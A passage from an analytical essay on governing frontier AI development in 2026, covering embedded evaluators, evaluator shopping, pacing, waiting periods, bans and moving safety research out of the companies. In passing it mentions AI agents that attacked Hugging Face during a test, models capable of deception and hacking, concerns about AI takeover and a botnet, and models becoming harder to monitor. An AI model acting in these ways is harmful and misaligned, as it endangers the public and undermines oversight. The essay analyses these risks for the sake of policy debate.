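Embedded evaluators can learn things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as whether managers ignored a warning during training. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders with enough access can publish findings that embarrass a company. But under Amodei's outline, embedded evaluators can only observe and report, not stop a release. A company can also end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

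In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that to eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money may come from people who have invested in the company.

In June, Anthropic (2026) had suggested some remedies in a framework for governments. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and might have to wait before taking a job there. A shared industry fund or the government could pay them. They would keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the company treated them. These rules would address much of Karpf's worry about pay, but only if they were compulsory.

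The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", where a developer seeks out the most lenient evaluator. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each qualified evaluator has an 80% chance of noticing. One evaluator chosen at random will wrongly pass it 20% of the time. If the developer can quietly consult three and publish only the best result, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent, at least one will wrongly pass the model about 49% of the time. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

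State laws have so far focused on disclosure. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The usefulness of a compulsory audit would depend on what the auditor has to assess. If the auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised very little will pass easily. Anthropic's proposal is better in this respect because the evaluator would also have to say whether it agrees with the developer's estimate of overall risk.

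On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still make refusing an audit embarrassing for a company. But if each company picks its own auditor, it will be tempted to pick a lenient one.

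### Letting the government block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. Under his proposal, developers would have to let a qualified third party test their models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks or reverse its release.

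Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers several versions of this power. In one of them, an agency could act only if it found one of four faults:

- The developer had not published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

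The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This would limit the damage a hostile or incompetent agency could do, but if the developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly judged a model safe, the agency would have to allow its release. Much would therefore depend on who chose the evaluator.

There are good reasons to limit the agency's power. Anthropic's account of the order that led it to suspend Fable 5 suggests that a government may act quickly without giving specific reasons. Governments are also customers, and officials who want a model for military purposes, as the Pentagon did, aren't neutral judges of it. Anthropic's framework would therefore hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a quick appeal to the courts.

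The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the strongest of these options. It would also have overridden state laws, although the company had written in June that Congress should not do so without passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

Courts can also judge a company after the event. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for the largest harms. Anthropic has warned investors that it may be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident. Its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so if a release did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $2 trillion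 could pay for at most a fifth.

### Too much trust in companies, or too much regulation

Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design its own supervision. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, have influence because the law places them in banks and allows heavy fines. Without that legal backing, Karpf expects AI supervisors to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

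On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus contains weaker commitments. thezvi reads it as leaving everything except embedded evaluators to industry-wide action. Anthropic's recent delay in training a model suggests that the promise isn't empty, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

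Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked three months earlier for the government to have the power to block models. Karpf's narrower point, that companies shouldn't write the rules, is more defensible, and the October draft is a good example of what can happen when they do.

The American Conservative warns of the opposite outcome, that governments will regulate too much and Anthropic will gain from it. It argues that only rich companies can afford to comply with heavy rules, so a law to "pace the frontier" would create a cartel. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies can discuss safety. The magazine compares this to the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted trade associations that would keep prices high. It adds that slower development would let the leading companies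 spend less without fear of being overtaken.

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily than small ones. If audits cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.06% for Anthropic, which earned around $35 billion in the year to September.

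Anthropic's June framework largely avoids this problem for start-ups. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a small company that adapts an existing model would be exempt. The objection is stronger against limits on the speed of development, because a rule that requires everyone to slow down can preserve the leader's advantage. It is also stronger against the exemption for safety talks, unless officials attend them, because companies allowed to discuss when a model is safe to release could easily end up agreeing on when to release it.

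Both critics agree that Anthropic's proposals serve the company's interests, but this doesn't show that the proposals are bad. A company that already pays for outside testing has reason to want its rivals to pay too, and the public may gain from that. Lawmakers could still check for regulatory capture by asking what new things a proposed rule would require its sponsor to do. Compulsory testing would change Anthropic's behaviour only a little, while randomly assigned evaluators and an agency able to block Claude's release would change it much more.

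### Consent to a risk

Suppose a company correctly estimates the benefits and harms of a release, and the benefits are much larger. Some people would still object that nobody had asked them. A surgeon may be right that an operation will help, but she still needs the patient's permission. Better evaluators make a company more competent at judging releases, but they don't give it legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others.

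Requiring consent from every person at risk wouldn't work, because one refusal would block any release, just as it would block any new road or power station. In such cases, people usually accept a decision by a government they can vote out, under laws that limit the risk.

Applied to AI, public authorisation could mean that:

- a legislature, not the developer, sets the level of risk that a release may impose
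- someone independent of the developer decides whether a model meets it, and publishes the reasons
- people outside the company can challenge the decision
- the authority can withdraw its permission later.

The companies have asked the public for advice on how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles its chatbot should follow, and OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of collecting such views. Consulting the public on whether to release a model at all would be harder, because the company might have to disclose dangerous details. The public's answer would also be only advice if the company could ignore it.

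Inventors have always imposed risks without permission, and society would have far fewer useful things if they had needed it. This is a good reason not to require authorisation for an ordinary chatbot, but it is a much weaker one when the possible harm is too large for any company to compensate, because the people affected can't then rely on the courts for a remedy. The seven founders who hold most of the votes at Anthropic may well be careful, but people who could die in an AI-assisted pandemic have no say in whether those founders should be in charge.

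A legitimate public authority can be less competent than the company it supervises, and it may represent only some of the people at risk. If Congress allowed a model that criminals then used against hospitals in Kenya, Kenyans would have had no more say than if Anthropic had decided alone. Kenya could ban the model within its borders, but this wouldn't stop an attack from abroad. Governments could give such people some say by agreeing on limits, though that would require countries that compete over AI to accept one another's inspections.

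## Slowing down, stopping, or separating the two jobs

Judging a frontier developer properly takes time. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 before the evaluators had finished. If developers release models faster than anyone can check them, better evaluators can solve only part of the problem, and the remaining option is to build more slowly.

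Pacing slows capability gains so that safeguards and institutions can keep up, while companies continue to train and sell new models. A pause temporarily stops all frontier training, and a ban permanently rules out some systems. A different idea is to let companies build the systems and give the safety work to someone else.

### What the extra time is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, three years after others first proposed it. He still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers couldn't study those failures in them. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do fail in these ways, and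 Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Two developments made the question urgent for Amodei. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build the next generation. This is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

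METR's visit produced some outside evidence for the first concern. Its evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. thezvi reports in *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts sharply in response. Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". thezvi also takes the danger seriously, but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much.

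Amodei explains well why alignment researchers can use extra time better now than in 2023, but he doesn't show that extra time would have been wasted then. He also wants to slow down so that the public can deliberate about AI, which people could have started doing in 2023 without a stronger model. Hospitals could have been repairing their networks since then, too. His reasoning could also justify waiting another year, because researchers will learn even more from next year's models than from this year's. Anyone who uses it to justify waiting until now has to explain why the danger didn't justify starting earlier.

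### Three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which could happen in any order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic could take alone. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

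He did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

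Other developers liked the plan more than governments did. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported it. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes but which does not slow development.

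In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe its five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. It also discloses serious incidents.
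2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test and audit the models. The authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model above a set level of capability if its safeguards have not improved to match.

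This goes further than Anthropic's June framework, which focused on releases. Control over training and internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the specific thresholds to an agency.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think the agency would fail. They say nobody knows how to tell reliably what a model might do in future, so companies would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on someone recognising a dangerous model. It matters less for the fourth, because the wait begins whenever a model is much more capable, whether or not anyone has found a danger in it.

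### What a waiting period would do

An invented example shows how the wait would slow a self-improving loop. Suppose a company takes six months to build its first model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The second model then takes three months and the third takes six weeks. Suppose also that nothing useful happens during a wait.

| Wait before each model helps to build the next | When the fifth model arrives | Gap between the fourth and fifth |
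|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months | 11 days |
| 14 days | 13.5 months | 25 days |
| 60 days | 19.5 months | 71 days |
| 90 days | 23.5 months | 101 days |

The wait makes little difference at first, while people do most of the work and each model takes half a year anyway. It becomes very important later, because it sets a minimum gap between models. Without it, people would have eleven days to study the fourth model before the fifth arrived.

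But even with a 90-day wait, the gap shrinks from six months to a little over three, so progress still speeds up. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, raised this objection, calling the proposed waits "too fast" and saying they would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. A wait also doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. And the table overstates the delay, because a company could keep working on the next model using the older one.

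The exemption for safety work will be hard to apply because so much of that work is dual-purpose. Somebody would have to read the project plans and decide which projects qualify. Embedded evaluators could do this if the company showed them which jobs had used the new model.

### What the companies slowed, and what continued

OpenAI stopped some of its training before Anthropic did. According to *Path to Astra*, in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the 28th. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It kept releasing products, launching GPT-6 Sol on 22 September. Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 were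 out by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

Amodei announced Anthropic's measures in his November essay. The most expensive was a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What Anthropic held back | What went on |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, from November until at least January | Research and development on a smaller scale |
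| General release of new frontier models, until it gets better at detecting misuse | Sales of existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November |
| Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, for 14 days after training | Safety and security research with the same model |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work such as alignment and security. It is moving more than 100 others. The Week's *Anthropic* puts the workforce at about 5,300, so this second group is roughly 2% of all employees, though a larger share of those who build models. The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters that few employees can access, and it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents all of these measures as experiments. He says no incident prompted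 the delay, and it will last longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can know whether the delay happened, since they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. But on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the weights against theft. A false statement there would be a legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. The prospectus also makes it less likely that Anthropic missed its schedule and came up with a better-sounding reason afterwards. Still, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay ordinary engineering would have required anyway.

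Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% the day the essay came out, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". That is accurate, but it would have been hard to see either from product launches alone.

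### How far a company can slow down alone

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival and the rival won't slow down, a six-week delay would cut its lead to two weeks.

| Who waits | The company's lead afterwards | Delay before anyone has the next level of capability |
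|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 weeks | None |
| The leader, for 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| The leader, for 12 weeks | 4 weeks behind | 8 weeks |
| Both, for 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |

A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead time to work on safety, but it can use that time only once. If it waits longer than its lead, it falls behind without delaying the frontier any further, and a rival decides how carefully to build the most advanced model. A company in second place doesn't delay the frontier by waiting, though it may make its own model safer. The best argument for a legally required waiting period is that no company loses ground if they all wait, which also gives a company that slows down alone a good reason to ask for one.

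A faster pace also leaves the leader with less lead time to use. A rival that needs eight weeks to match the leader would need only four if it worked twice as fast. To stay eight weeks ahead, the leader would have to speed up too.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, applies this to Anthropic. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. It would then complete the jump to superintelligence and gamble on a pivotal act, a single step drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. One of CA23's main objections is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

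Anthropic has not described its strategy this way, and thezvi thinks it has no real plan. But the objection applies to anyone who hopes to get ahead first and be careful later, whether or not they plan a pivotal act. A month is long enough for some work. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment reduced known failures within 48 hours, using tests that people had already built. But a month is very short for finding failures that nobody has a test for, which would be the main purpose of a pause just before superintelligence.

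A short lead would also weaken Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while the company is clearly ahead. If its lead were less than a month, the promise might never apply.

CA23 does give the strategy some credit, as it is one of the few plans anyone has laid out in full, commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 says the strategy might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment turned out to be negligible.

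The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but disagrees with people who think a careful company should stop even if nobody follows. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks the global pause probably won't happen, and that the world's chances will then be worse if everyone who takes alignment seriously has left the companies. Anthropic made a similar point in June, saying that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up".

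thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit the major companies and raise the alarm do get results. There is some evidence for this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, and his post has had nearly 150 million views, according to Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*. Amodei called for a slower pace soon afterwards, though he gives other reasons for it. Alexander's argument is also much weaker for an engineer who only makes models more capable than for one who works on alignment.

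In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In practice, that means working for a common limit. Charlie Bullock, who liked most of the November essay, proposes a test in which someone writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong bills.

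### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On the day Amodei's essay was published, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it does what its makers intend. They argue that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures are shown to work and people's abilities grow. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

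This is a bigger concession than Amodei's. He wants safeguards to catch up with capability, after which development can continue. Altman and Brockman's proposal could rule out building a model because it is too capable, even if it passed every safety test.

Altman and Brockman propose a series of capability thresholds. The main condition at the first would be that people can monitor what the model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed and asked other developers to do the same. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,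 also want an international body for slowing development, and a shared measure would give it something to enforce.

As Tech Trenches points out, the statement gives no number, date or enforcer. The number would be hard to choose because AI doesn't exceed people by the same amount at everything. thezvi credits Claude with helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but says in the same post that AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing. A limit based on mathematical ability would rule out existing models, while one based on writing might not take effect for years. Each of the abilities that worry people most, such as hacking and persuasion, would need its own limit.

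Meta's Zuckerberg doesn't think the industry as a whole needs to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that he told companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Meta had just delayed its Muse model, which he could cite as evidence that self-policing works. Deciding separately also keeps companies from sharing a mistake, such as a misplaced threshold that delays useful models everywhere. But a company that decides alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts, and Meta had less to lose from a delay than a company in first place. Amodei objects to self-regulation because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

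### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just slow down a little. A ban would not depend on companies' goodwill or require regulators to decide whether each new superintelligent model was safe.

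A ban on superintelligence could delay cures that would save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save five million lives a year and a ban delays it by ten years. The delay would cause 50 million deaths, about 0.6% of the people now alive. The ban would still prevent more expected deaths than it causes if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.6 percentage points, even leaving out future generations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts that chance above 10% within a decade. If a ban would work, someone who shares his estimate can't reject it because of the lost cures alone. A permanent ban would also allow models that fall short of superintelligence, and some of the cures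 may come from those.

It is harder to say whether the ban would work, because an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. If they built the same systems a year later, the ban would reduce the risk very little and might increase it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. thezvi thinks the lead is larger, because following a frontier is easier than advancing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, but that doesn't show how fast Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would advance with nobody ahead of it.

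A milder form of the same objection applies to Amodei's waiting period. Four waits of 90 days add up to nearly a year, which could use up the whole American lead if Chinese companies did not wait. He relies on export controls to prevent this, and supports three bills that would track chips sold abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for 18 months. Those measures would slow Chinese developers but also make it harder to ask China for an agreement.

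An international ban would avoid the problem if countries could check on one another. In June Anthropic suggested a verifiable slowdown, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American. Inspectors could probably count large data centres, as they can missiles, but it would be harder to see what the chips inside were doing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think Anthropic was sincere, and expected Amodei to "keep going full speed ahead". The delay in November is weak evidence against that.

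Only one of Amodei's three reasons for opposing a pause, the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead, depends on other countries. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, China is not his real objection, and he needs to show why he thinks safe development is possible and how he would find out if he was wrong.

### Giving the safety work to someone else

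A company that does both jobs can fall behind in one by spending time on the other. Separating the jobs would remove that conflict. Companies would build the models, and independent institutes or a public project would do the safety research and help society prepare.

METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI already study frontier models without selling any, and they could do far more with more money. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the year to September would have raised about $350 million. An institute with its own chips also couldn't lose them to a product launch, whereas OpenAI's superalignment team depended on the company for all of its chips.

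The weakness of separating the two jobs is that an institute with no staff inside the companies would probably learn less than embedded evaluators do. thezvi reports that even the embedded evaluators have not received everything that "employee-like access" implies, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and access is expensive and annoying to provide. METR also could not publish most of its best evidence from inside Anthropic.

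Some safety work also has to happen while a model is in training. Outsiders can invent a method for making models more honest and try it on small ones, but the developer has to use it on its large models and notice if it fails. If a company's safety researchers all moved to an outside institute, fewer people at the company would recognise a warning sign, and those who remained would have the most to gain from ignoring it. Separation therefore works much better for testing, judging releases and helping defenders than for alignment training.

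A public project could solve the problem of access by building frontier models, but the government would then have both jobs, a military that wants to use the models, and no higher authority to object. A smaller project would give a public laboratory copies of the companies' weights and enough computing power to study them. Independent researchers could then look inside the strongest models without another competitor joining the race. The laboratory would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from, so it would need security as good as the companies'.

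A company could also keep both jobs and give up the lead. Much safety research, including tests for deception and systems for monitoring agents, doesn't need the best model, and a company slightly behind the frontier gives its rivals less reason to hurry. Anthropic did something like this when it held back the first Claude in 2022. A company that gave up the lead would earn less and have less influence, though Amodei accepts that good practices still spread to some extent from companies that aren't in front. It would also discover new kinds of failure later than the leader, perhaps after the leader had released a model that had them.
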